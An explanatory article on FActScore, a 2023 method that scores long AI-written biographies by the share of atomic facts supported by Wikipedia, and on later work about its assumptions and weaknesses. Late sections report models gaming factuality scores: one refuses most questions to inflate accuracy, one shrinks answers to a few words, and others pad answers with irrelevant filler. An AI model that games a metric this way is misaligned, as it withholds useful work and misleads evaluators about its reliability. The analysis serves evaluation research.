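# FActScore: the 2023 study that found ChatGPT's biographies about 58% supported by Wikipedia

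## What did the study measure, and how?

FActScore measures the share of facts in a long machine-written text that a trusted source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced it by scoring biographies. Fact-checkers compared the biographies with English Wikipedia and found that it supported, on average, 58.3% of the facts in a ChatGPT biography, compared with 42.5% for InstructGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI.

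InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) was a text model that OpenAI offered to programmers, ChatGPT was its new chatbot, and PerplexityAI was a service that combined a search engine with a language model. All three were systems of 2022 and early 2023. Later models have long since replaced them, so the scores are now only of historical interest, but the method is still in use.

FActScore addresses the problem that a long answer is rarely all true or all false. Min and colleagues found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 separate pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Calling such a sentence "partly true" doesn't measure how much of it is supported.

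Earlier researchers had handled sentences that mix supported and unsupported facts in two ways. Some added a label for partial support, but that label is subjective and annotators tend to disagree about it. Others counted a sentence as supported only if every fact in it was, which discards most of the information. Min and colleagues give the example of two short biographies that both score zero under this rule, although two thirds of the facts in one are supported and only a tenth in the other.

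### The unit and the yardstick

Min and colleagues split each text into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and had each one judged separately. For example, a sentence that gives Thierry Henry's date of birth and calls him a French football coach, pundit and former player contains five atomic facts: his birth date, his nationality and each of his three occupations.

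Small units of this kind came out of research on summaries. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) wanted to grade summaries without assuming that one ideal summary exists, so they collected several human summaries of the same news stories and broke them into "summarization content units", none bigger than a clause. In one set, on the Lockerbie bombing, all four summaries said that two Libyans had been officially accused, and three dated the indictment to 1991. The accusation therefore got a weight of four and the date a weight of three, and a new summary scored well if it contained units with high weights. In FActScore, Min and colleagues kept the small units but dropped the weights, and they graded whether the content was right rather than how well it was chosen.

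Those two concerns correspond roughly to factual precision, the share of the facts in a text that have support, and factual recall, the share of the facts a text should contain that it does contain. FActScore measures only precision. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that gets its facts right but omits how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded from it, so its precision is high but its recall is low. A model that writes less and includes only facts it is likely to get right can score better than one that attempts a full account.

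The study judged whether each fact was supported by checking it against a knowledge source, which was English Wikipedia. Min and colleagues deliberately avoided the word "true" because sources conflict, and they wanted the verdict to depend on a source that the reader of the text would trust rather than on a single global truth. As a result, a true statement counts against the model if Wikipedia doesn't contain it.

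### The formula and what it assumes

Write y for one response, here one biography. Its score is

f(y) = (number of supported atomic facts in y) ÷ (number of all atomic facts in y)

and the score of a model M is

FActScore(M) = the mean of f(y) over all the prompts that M answers.

FActScore averages the scores of individual biographies, so each one has the same weight regardless of length. If a model writes one biography with ten facts, nine of them supported, and another with forty facts, sixteen of them supported, the biographies score 90% and 40%. The model's FActScore is then 65%, although only half of its 50 facts are supported. ChatGPT's 58.3% is likewise an average across biographies, not the percentage of all its facts that were supported.

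The definition ends with "that M answers", so the average excludes abstentions (responses in which the model declines to write the biography) rather than counting them as zeros.

The software that Min (2023) published alongside the paper includes a penalty that is not in the formula. By default, it lowers the score of any response with fewer than ten facts, or about two sentences, which reduces the advantage of writing very little. Users can switch the penalty off, and according to Min it seldom changes the ranking of systems unless one of them always writes very short responses.

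The formula gives a meaningful number only under three assumptions, which Min and colleagues state outright:

1. Whether the knowledge source supports a given fact is not open to debate.
2. Every atomic fact is equally important.
3. The pieces of information in the knowledge source do not conflict or overlap with one another.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of the method, rests on the same three.

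Min and colleagues chose test material that suited their assumptions. Biographies consist largely of specific, objective statements (dates, jobs, places, titles), which helps with the first assumption, and they allow a test across nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. Wikipedia covers people reasonably well and is mostly consistent, which helps with the third, although its article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave one starting year for his term as ambassador to the Holy See in the text and another in a table. Min and colleagues say the method does not apply to opinion or to anything nuanced and open-ended.

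Neither choice addresses the second assumption, that all facts matter equally. The facts in a biography vary widely in importance, yet a wrong birthplace lowers a model's score as much as a false claim that someone won a Nobel Prize. Equal weighting is a convention, and its advantage is that annotators don't have to judge the importance of each of roughly 17,000 facts.

### From 183 names to labelled facts

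The researchers chose people from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and kept only those with a Wikipedia page. They grouped these people by fame and region. They measured fame by the larger of two counts, how often a person appears in Wikipedia and how many views the person's page received. Either count alone can understate a person's fame, because software that links names to people misses some mentions and page titles do not always match. The appendix to *FActScore* lists five fame bands: under 100, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and over 100,000. The researchers used citizenship to assign each person to one of four regions: North America; Europe and the Middle East; Asia and the Pacific; or Latin America and Africa.

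The researchers drew 183 people evenly from 20 groups (five bands by four regions), or about nine per group, so roughly two fifths of the subjects come from the two most obscure bands. People presumably ask chatbots for biographies of famous people more often, so the average score is not an estimate of what a typical ChatGPT user encountered in 2023. The even draw does allow the obscure and the famous to be compared on equal terms.

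The researchers then gave each of the three systems the same prompt, "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name, for all 183 names, which produced 549 responses. They wrote rules to detect abstentions and removed them, leaving 505 biographies. In the published code, a PerplexityAI response counts as an abstention if it opens with a phrase such as "I could not find any information", and a more general rule looks for responses that begin with "I'm sorry". The remaining biographies averaged between 110 and 155 words, depending on the system, and contained 26 to 41 atomic facts each.

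The researchers next split the biographies into individual facts. To save time, they had InstructGPT, one of the three systems being tested, draft the split sentence by sentence from a prompt with worked examples, and human annotators revised it. The worked examples encourage a very fine split. A sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins yields one fact that he was the Command Module Pilot, another that he held that role on Apollo 11, and a third that adds the year 1969. Min and colleagues report that annotators split InstructGPT's facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the draft was too fine about twice as often as it was too coarse.

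A second group of annotators did the labelling. These were freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise. The researchers hired them through the job site Upwork at 15 to 25 dollars an hour, after a two-hour qualification test. For each fact they chose one of three labels:

- **Supported**: Wikipedia shows the fact to be correct.
- **Not-supported**: Wikipedia contradicts the fact, or has nothing on it.
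- **Irrelevant**: the fact has no bearing on the request and should go from the biography whether or not it is correct.

The annotators could search all of Wikipedia, not just the subject's own page, but could not use other sources or their own knowledge. They also corrected the text as they went, replacing a wrong date or deleting a claim they couldn't fix.

The annotators' instructions cover several difficult cases. A fact keeps the context of its sentence. If a biography says Marie Curie won her Nobel Prize in Chemistry while at the Sorbonne, "Marie Curie was at the Sorbonne" is Supported only if she was there when she won. A statement that is true but misleading is Not-supported. For example, Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced but later remarried, so the statement that they divorced is Not-supported unless a later sentence mentions the remarriage. When two facts overlap, annotators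 judge the second only on what it adds to the first. If a biography says a man won the Grammy Award in 2013, but he actually won an Academy Award that year, "he won the Grammy Award" is Not-supported. The next fact, "he won the Grammy Award in 2013", is Supported because it adds only the date, which is correct. A statement labeled Supported can therefore be false when read on its own.

Labelling the three systems' biographies of one person took 25 minutes on average, and Min and colleagues report a total of about 76 hours for all 183 people. The labelling cost around $2,000, or $4 per biography. That is cheap for one study but expensive for anyone who wants to test every new model, so the researchers also built software to estimate the score. They paid two people to label the same biographies for a tenth of the material, to check whether their labels agreed.

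### One sentence, eight facts

A sentence from the biography of Ylona Garcia, a singer and actress, illustrates the labels. It lists three television shows in which she has supposedly appeared, with the name of the first spelled out in brackets. It breaks down as follows.

| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on various television shows | Supported |
| One of them is *ASAP* | Supported |
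| The letters ASAP are short for "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party" | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television show | Supported |
| Garcia has been on *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not-supported |
| That programme is a television show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia has been on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not-supported |
| That programme, too, is a television show | Irrelevant |

Four of the eight facts are Supported, two are Not-supported and two are Irrelevant. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so the sentence scores 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. It would score zero if only wholly correct sentences counted.

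A score of one half seems about right for a partly correct sentence, but the example also shows how much the score depends on the way the sentence is split into facts. The sentence names three shows that Garcia appeared in, and only one of those appearances is supported. The score is higher than one third because mentioning *ASAP* adds two more facts, what its initials stand for and that it is a television show, and each counts as much as the appearance itself.

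The two Irrelevant labels are for details that serve only to describe a mistaken claim, even when the details are true, like *Maalaala Mo Kaya* being a television show. The annotators' instructions give the example of a biography that says the actor Brad Johnson made his debut in *Always*, Steven Spielberg's 1989 film. That gives three atomic facts: *Always* was his debut, Spielberg directed it, and it came out in 1989. The first is false, because Johnson's debut was *Nam Angels*. The other two are true, but they are there only to describe his debut, so an editor who corrected the film would remove them. Labelling them Irrelevant gives the sentence a score of zero. If they counted as Supported, the sentence would score two out of three despite its false central claim, and a model could raise its score by adding accurate details to its errors.

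Repeated facts are also Irrelevant, even when correct. If the biography later mentions that Johnson also appeared in *Nam Angels*, that fact is Irrelevant because the corrected sentence already contains it. The 2013 in the Grammy example depends on a false claim, as the release date of *Always* does, but the instructions allow it to be Supported. This is apparently because the 2013 date is still about the man himself, while the release date is only about a film.

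Annotators also used the Irrelevant label for facts that had nothing to do with the request. When asked for a biography of John Estes, one system wrote a sentence about William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. All four atomic facts in that sentence are Irrelevant, which affects the score the same way as getting all four wrong.

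## How accurate were the biographies, and where did the errors fall?

InstructGPT's biographies contained 26.3 atomic facts on average and scored 42.5%. ChatGPT's contained 34.7 and scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI's contained 40.8 and scored 71.5%. The highest scorer also wrote the most, so the ranking can't be explained by systems raising their precision by writing less. The systems differed much more in how many facts they got right than in how many they got wrong. Multiplying the number of facts by the score gives a count per biography, though only roughly, because the score is an average of percentages. InstructGPT got about 11 facts right, ChatGPT 20 and PerplexityAI 29, while about 15, 14 and 12 facts respectively lost points.

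### Famous and obscure people

In *FActScore*, ChatGPT's precision fell from about 80% for the best-known people (by Wikipedia mentions or page views) to 16% for the most obscure. The other two systems showed the same trend. Each of the five fame bands had only about 37 people, so each band's score is less exact than the overall average.

The 58% is an average over equal numbers of famous and obscure people. In 2023, someone who asked ChatGPT mainly about presidents and film stars would have received biographies with closer to 80% of their claims supported by Wikipedia, while for minor officials the share would have been far below 58%.

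Thin Wikipedia pages could produce a similar pattern, since a true fact about an obscure person counts against the model if Wikipedia omits it. To check this, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about people in the two most obscure bands. They found support for three, including the fact that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir. With a sample this small, the true share of such facts with support elsewhere on the web could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Even 27% would raise the lowest band's score from 16% to just under 40%, less than half the score for famous people.

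PerplexityAI's score fell by half as the people became more obscure, or by 64% when the researchers scored whole sentences instead of atomic facts. This was unexpected because Kandpal and colleagues (2022) and Mallen and colleagues (2023) had found that models answer short questions about rare subjects less accurately, but stay accurate when they can retrieve documents. A biography is a harder test because it needs dozens of facts rather than one, and the search has to find the right person first.

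The search software may also handle obscure names poorly. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes this problem in dense retrievers, which find passages by comparing numerical representations of meaning. These retrievers work mainly for common entities, and on simple questions about named entities they do far worse than an older keyword method. PerplexityAI used a commercial search engine that may have worked differently, so this is only a possible explanation for its drop.

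Later models still do worse on obscure people. *ADAM* (2025), a set of biographical questions, reports that GPT-4 answered about 65% correctly for little-known people and over 90% for very famous ones. Retrieval narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reused the 2023 biography task and fame bands, and found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, was still much less precise about people in the two most obscure bands.

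A model may get a rare fact wrong because it never learned the fact or because it can't retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues separated these causes using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer ordinary questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions (for example, from person to band and from band to person).

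Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but 63.3% of the rare ones. When the model could reason before answering, its recall of the rare facts rose by 20 points and the gap shrank from about 21 points to 12.5. So the strongest recent models have trouble with rare facts mostly because they fail to recall them. That may not have been true of ChatGPT in 2023. The smaller models that Calderon and colleagues tested had often not stored the facts. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest, lacked 85% of them.

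### Early and late facts

All three systems were less precise towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest two causes. Biographies open with facts such as nationality and profession, which appear often in the training data, so the model is more likely to get them right. An early mistake can also lead to later ones, because a language model generates each word based on the text so far.

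The labelling rules may contribute too, although this is an inference and not a finding of the study. Facts that merely elaborate on an earlier error get the label Irrelevant. They can only come after that error, and they lower the score even when they are true. About a tenth of ChatGPT's facts had this label, enough to matter if they cluster later in the text.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested the possible causes separately, using the same 183 people. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for biographies of 100 to 500 words. Their software checked each fact against a Wikipedia page and then, if necessary, against Google results. Precision fell with length, from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500, even though the software had no Irrelevant label, so the labelling rules can't be the whole explanation.

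To see whether errors spread, Zhao and colleagues put mistakes into the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they moved Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The results hardly changed after the first sentence:

| Part of the biography | Original opening | Altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
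| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

In the unaltered biographies, a fact was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but there was no detectable link between errors in facts further apart.

The amount of preceding text made no difference either. GPT-4o wrote between 100 and about 400 words on the person's early life, then a 200-word section on their career. The precision of the career section stayed above 92% however long the early-life section was.

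GPT-4o was less accurate when it had to write more about a single topic. When it wrote 400 words on early life and, separately, 400 words on career, 86.0% of the facts were correct. When it wrote two 400-word texts, each split between the two topics, 88.3% were correct. Other pairs of topics gave similar gains. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can reproduce reliably and fills the remaining space with doubtful ones. Min and colleagues similarly suggest that well-known facts come first.

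Running out of facts doesn't quite explain one of the study's examples. A 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dated his term as Chief Justice of Andhra Pradesh from February 2010, so the model had already covered the appointment when the 200-word version wrongly dated it to 2009.

A wrong birth date is also a mild test of whether errors spread, because little else in a biography depends on it, whereas a wrong profession could make every sentence about the person's career wrong. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) altered earlier answers more thoroughly, using a task that requires no factual recall. Models had to replace each letter in a long DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G), so each answer was independent of the others. Corrupting earlier letters still made the next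 one more likely to be wrong, and correcting earlier mistakes helped, though by less. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, but 95% of that loss had occurred by about the 67th letter. Errors can therefore spread even when later answers don't logically depend on earlier ones, although this task is very different from writing a biography.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the decline in eleven open models on the original biography task and others. For Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, the estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 13.8% at the start of a biography to about 45% at the end, with a wide margin of error. Chakrabarti argues that larger models deteriorate faster, and in relative terms they did. The error rate rose by 39% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 230% in the 32-billion-parameter one. But the larger model started with a far lower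 error rate, which inflates its percentage increase. In percentage points, the rises were much closer, at about 26 and 32.

Chakrabarti also found that an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, with the higher figures in larger models. The comparison used only responses that contained both kinds of claim, to keep hard topics from explaining the result, though they still might in part because some periods of a person's life are more obscure than others. To test this more directly, Chakrabarti used software that suppressed certain words between an unsupported claim and the next claim. These were words to which the model and a stronger one gave unusually different probabilities. This prevented 21 to 60% of the follow-on errors, which suggests that errors cause further errors, but the correction also draws on information from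 the stronger model.

A model writing freely sets the order of its facts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) fixed the order by putting five questions about one topic into a single prompt. Across 600 topics and 16 small models, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. Most models also did better when they answered the same questions one at a time. The order of the questions may partly explain the fall, however, because another model wrote them from Wikipedia articles and may have started with the most prominent facts.

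Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that errors came in runs, with accuracy falling from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so the runs may have occurred simply because some topics were obscure.

GPT-4o's accuracy declines more because it runs out of familiar facts than because early errors lead to later ones, though the second cause may matter more in smaller open models. None of these experiments used the three systems from the 2023 study, so each cause's share of the decline in the original biographies remains unknown.

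*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in errors towards the end of responses in WildHallucinations, a test about subjects that came up in real chatbot conversations. Chakrabarti found a rise on the same test in ten of eleven models. Length may explain the disagreement. The responses without a rise contained up to about a dozen claims, compared with 26 to 41 facts in the 2023 biographies, and may have ended before the model ran out of facts it had learned.

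Errors were also more common toward the end of a sentence. In 157 ChatGPT biographies, *HalluEntity* (2025) found errors in 9% of the first six words of a sentence, 25% of the middle words and 36% of the last six. This is probably because sentences in biographies tend to open with the person's name and end with a date, place or title. Numbers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 12% for prepositions.

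### Why search did not bring PerplexityAI near 100%

Min and colleagues point out that a system that copied its text from the right Wikipedia page should score 100%. PerplexityAI could search the web but still scored below 75%. Its Irrelevant facts outnumbered its Not-supported ones by about four to three. It often copied search results that had little to do with the person. About 25% of its biographies contained off-topic sentences, compared with 1.3% for ChatGPT and 0.5% for InstructGPT.

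Min and colleagues then classified 30 of PerplexityAI's Not-supported facts, chosen at random.

| Problem | Share of the 30 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of one Wikipedia sentence contradicts the claim | 33.3% | Eric Hacker was Pitcher of the Year (Wikipedia: Pitcher of the Week) |
| The meaning of one sentence contradicts it | 10.0% | *Zero* was a successful film (Wikipedia: a commercial failure) |
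| The page as a whole gives it no support | 23.3% | Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (neither page mentions the other) |
| The claim is subjective | 16.7% | Chadwick Boseman's achievements were heroic |
| The claim is irrelevant | 3.3% | Little information exists about Zamfir Arbore |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 3.3% | The film *Kick* won its director several debut awards (a table lists one) |
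| The annotator made a mistake | 10.0% | Arbore worked for *Românul* (another Wikipedia page confirms it) |

In 13 of the 30 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. The correct information was easy to find, and PerplexityAI either missed it or garbled it. Some of the seven claims without support anywhere on the page may be true, since PerplexityAI searched beyond Wikipedia. Four more cases weren't the system's fault, since three were annotators' mistakes and one was an error in Wikipedia. Even a claim copied from Wikipedia can lower the score if it is subjective. The line about Boseman came from his Wikipedia page, which quoted a journalist, but PerplexityAI presented it as fact.

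PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not help readers tell which sentences to trust. These figures don't measure whether the cited pages supported the sentences.

Later researchers examined the cited pages. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues collected answers from ten search-augmented models to 11,200 real questions and judged that 30.6% of 761,495 citations distorted their source. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports that Xu and colleagues found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of citations and the second is a share of claims.

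*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) traces some of these failures to models that answer from the short snippets in a list of search results without opening any page. Search raised accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 points in every configuration studied. But answers that relied on snippets alone had unfaithful citations 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Unfaithful citations were also a strong sign that an answer was outdated. On one set of questions, 27 of 33 citations in outdated answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 in current ones.

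## How much does the 58% depend on what is counted?

ChatGPT's 58.3% depends on several decisions about what to count. Leaving refusals out of the average raised the score by about eight points, and counting irrelevant facts as failures lowered it by about six. PerplexityAI still ranks first and InstructGPT last under every alternative in the table below.

### Refusals and irrelevant facts

ChatGPT declined to write 26 of the 183 biographies, PerplexityAI 17 and InstructGPT one. *FActScore* gives the average share of each label across all 183 prompts, with abstentions as a separate category, so anyone can recalculate the scores under other counting rules.

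| System | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | Published score | Score if abstentions count as zero | Score without Irrelevant facts (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 85.4% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 42.3% | 49.5% |

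ChatGPT's published 58% covers only the 85.8% of prompts that it answered and leaves out its 26 refusals. If refusals count as zero, the score falls to 50.0%, and ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT shrinks by about half, from 15.8 points to 7.7.

Zero is a harsh score for a refusal, though. A refusal gives the reader no information, but it doesn't mislead them as a biography full of false claims would, and that biography would also score zero. Another option is to count the supported facts per request, including requests the model refused. The average is roughly 11 for InstructGPT, 17 for ChatGPT and 26 for PerplexityAI, so ChatGPT still gave users more supported facts than InstructGPT did.

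Min and colleagues write that declining to write about some people "presumably" improved the precision of ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, but they did not test this. InstructGPT wrote about almost everyone, so if it scored much lower on the 26 people ChatGPT declined to write about than on the others, that would suggest ChatGPT was skipping hard cases. A direct test would require ChatGPT's own biographies of those 26 people. Had it scored 16% on them, as it did on the most obscure people it wrote about, its overall score would have been about 52%.

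In a more extreme case, a score that ignores refusals rose even though the model gave fewer correct answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retested five methods of training models to be more accurate, including KnowRL, which reports accuracy only on the questions that the model attempts. On 500 short factual questions, the released KnowRL model scored 5.7% by this measure, compared with 2.0% for the model it started from. But it declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and gave two correct answers, down from nine.

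KnowRL's training gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. A model with probability p of being right therefore averages 3p − 1 points if it answers, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. Even so, when Amatya and colleagues reran the training with the published settings, the model refused only about 0.2% of the time.

The score also depends on whether irrelevant facts are counted. Excluding them gives ChatGPT 50.0 ÷ (50.0 + 27.5), or 64.5%. This is approximate because the exact figure would be an average of each biography's percentage. PerplexityAI's score rises the most, by about 14 points to 85.4%, but its increase is arguably the least justified because it so often strayed from the person it was asked about. The 85.4% measures only its accuracy when it kept to the subject.

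### Who decides that a fact has support?

Where two people labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's facts, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. Two people applying the labels at random, in the proportions above, would agree by chance on about 45% of ChatGPT's facts and 55% of PerplexityAI's. At 90% agreement, two annotators' overall scores for the same facts can differ by at most ten points, and they would differ by that much only if every disagreement went the same way.

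Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of the disagreements to facts whose support is debatable. For instance, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but he commercialised the metal detector and did not invent it. Chadwick Boseman produced one music video, which may not be enough to call him a producer. Another 21% of the disagreements were mistakes. The method assumes that support is not open to debate, which is mostly but not always true even for biographies.

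Agreement between annotators also doesn't reveal errors that both make, such as overlooking a fact because it is on a page other than the subject's own. Three of the 30 re-examined Not-supported labels for PerplexityAI were wrong. If a tenth of all its Not-supported labels were wrong, correcting them would raise its score by only about one point, because it had so few Not-supported labels.

Gaps in Wikipedia could matter more. The researchers searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts and found support for a tenth of them. About 32% of the facts in an average ChatGPT biography were Not-supported, so if the same rate held for all of them, the score would rise about three points, to 61.5%. Because the sample was so small, the adjusted score could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 67%. The sample also covered only obscure people, whose Wikipedia pages tend to be thin, so the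 correction across all biographies is probably smaller.

Amatya and colleagues found a much larger effect. They had software check biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, against web search results and against the subject's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims was 35.1% with web search and 14.0% with Wikipedia. Switching to Wikipedia also changed which training methods seemed to help, moving two of the five from below the untrained model to above it.

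That gap probably overstates the effect on the 2023 scores. The software was given only passages from one article, while the human annotators could search all of Wikipedia. Two of the researchers checked a sample of claims by hand. Among the claims on which they agreed, they found that Wikipedia did support 22% of those the software had marked as unsupported. *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Kim, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) found that the source matters in other languages too.

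### How finely should one split a sentence?

The instructions for splitting sentences include an example sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins. According to the sentence, NASA chose him in 1963 for its third group of astronauts, and he was later the back-up Command Module Pilot for Gemini 7. The sample answer splits this into eight facts. The first is that Collins became an astronaut. Each of the next four repeats the fact before it and adds a detail, such as that he was one of the third group or that NASA selected the group. The last detail added is the year.

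If the year is wrong, one of the eight facts is unsupported and the sentence scores 87.5%. A coarser split might produce three claims: that Collins joined NASA's third group of astronauts in 1963, that he was a back-up pilot, and that this was for Gemini 7. The same wrong year would then leave one of three claims unsupported, and the score would be 67%.

Nesting can also make one error count several times. Suppose the year is right but Collins belonged to a different group. The words "third group" appear in four of the eight facts. The human annotators judged each fact only on what it added to the one before, so they would reject one of the four. Someone who judged each fact on its own would reject all four, and the score would drop to 50%.

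In the 2023 study, human annotators corrected the software's division of biographies into claims. Later researchers have mostly relied on software alone, and different programs give very different counts. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 300 answers to medical questions. The original FActScore instructions produced 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore's own method 13.6, and VeriScore, which is designed to extract only verifiable claims, 3.9.

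Extracting more claims did not produce more information. Huang and colleagues examined three answers by hand and considered only 14 of the 75 claims extracted using the FActScore instructions valid and 18 redundant. Splitting sentences can also create claims that are not in the text. For example, a sentence beginning "If the tests are rare or uncommon" yielded the claim that the tests are rare.

Medical advice is unusually hard to split into claims because it is full of conditions and suggestions. Biographies seem to be easier. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) scored the 157 ChatGPT biographies from 2023 with three splitting methods and the same judging model. One method keeps dates and other qualifications inside each claim, another breaks everything into short triples such as "France, located in, Europe", and the third attaches qualifications to a triple but scores them separately.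 With each method, the scores differed from the human ones by an average of 8 to 9 points per biography, including differences caused by the judging model's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also found that their scores came closer to the human ones when they counted repeated information only once. In a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo, their software extracted two trophies and attached "played for Corinthians" to both, so it counted three pieces of information as four units.

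Even a fixed method doesn't always split a text into the same claims. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the responses.

### Filler and very short answers

If every supported claim earns the same credit, a model can raise its score by adding easy ones. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, one model responded to a question about a garden designer called Diego Suarez by stating that it had no information about him, then describing what garden designers do and naming some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. Another answer, meant to be about Rangi Te Kanawa, moved on to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

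Under the 2023 rules, human annotators would have marked such claims Irrelevant, which would have lowered the score. Software that checks only whether a claim has support gives them full credit. It can also give credit to near-duplicates. In one biography, VeriScore counted the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader twice because the two versions differed by a single letter. A filter called Core is meant to prevent this by selecting claims that are distinct and informative. It reduced the number of claims per medical answer in *MedScore* from 13.6 to 8.2.

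A biography could score well by combining true facts about two people with the same name. Each fact would have support somewhere in Wikipedia, but the biography as a whole would not describe a real person. Fact-by-fact checking catches this only if the annotator notices which person each page is about. In the 2023 study, about 5% of the disagreements between annotators came from confusion over identity, such as between Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso.

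Amatya and colleagues tested whether training for factuality encourages tricks of this kind. They applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B and scored the results with VeriScore, which checks claims against web search. None of the methods made the model substantially more factual. A method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but its biographies averaged three words, down from 274 before training, and 0.4 supported claims, down from 12.

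The evidence on filler is less clear. A method called FactGRPO rewards supported claims almost regardless of relevance, and Amatya and colleagues conclude that the model exploits this. They have shown that the reward rises with the amount of filler, but not that the model learned to add filler to raise it. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the bottom of the range for the methods that wrote full answers (36% to 46%). Removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision on biographies by about 4 points, compared with 7 for the untrained model, though on more general questions it lost slightly more than the untrained model (15 points against 13). The researchers could run only about a tenth of the published training steps, and longer training might have produced more filler.

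The length penalty in the *FActScore* software gives some protection against very short answers. Release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, a service that tracks software packages, compare it to the penalty in BLEU, a score for machine translation. BLEU multiplies the score of an overly short translation by e^(1 − r/c), where c is its length and r is the target length. With a target of ten facts, the same formula would give a fully supported biography 37% if it had five facts and 78% if it had eight. Above ten facts there is no penalty, so a model could cut its biographies from 35 facts to 12 without losing points.

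Cutting doubtful facts raises precision. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on its own answers after removing the facts it was least confident about. Before training, 5.5% of its biographies were at least 90% accurate and none were completely accurate. Asking for only information it was 90% or 100% confident in didn't help. After training, 12.6% met the 90% target when the prompt asked for it, and 23.6% were completely accurate when the prompt asked for that. The training added little or no knowledge, so most of the improvement must have come from leaving facts out.

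### Missing facts and important facts

A model may leave out exactly what the reader needs, as in the biography of Mary I that never explains how she reached the throne. Min and colleagues concede that such omissions blur the line between precision and recall, since an answer with that kind of gap hardly counts as a correct response to the request.

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how little leaving out key information affects the score. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then make two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information falsified. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for example, the first copy omitted the Apache and the second named the Sioux. On open-ended requests, including biographies, the average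 FActScore was 83.6% for both the originals and the copies with the key information missing. Falsifying that information lowered the score to 78.8%.

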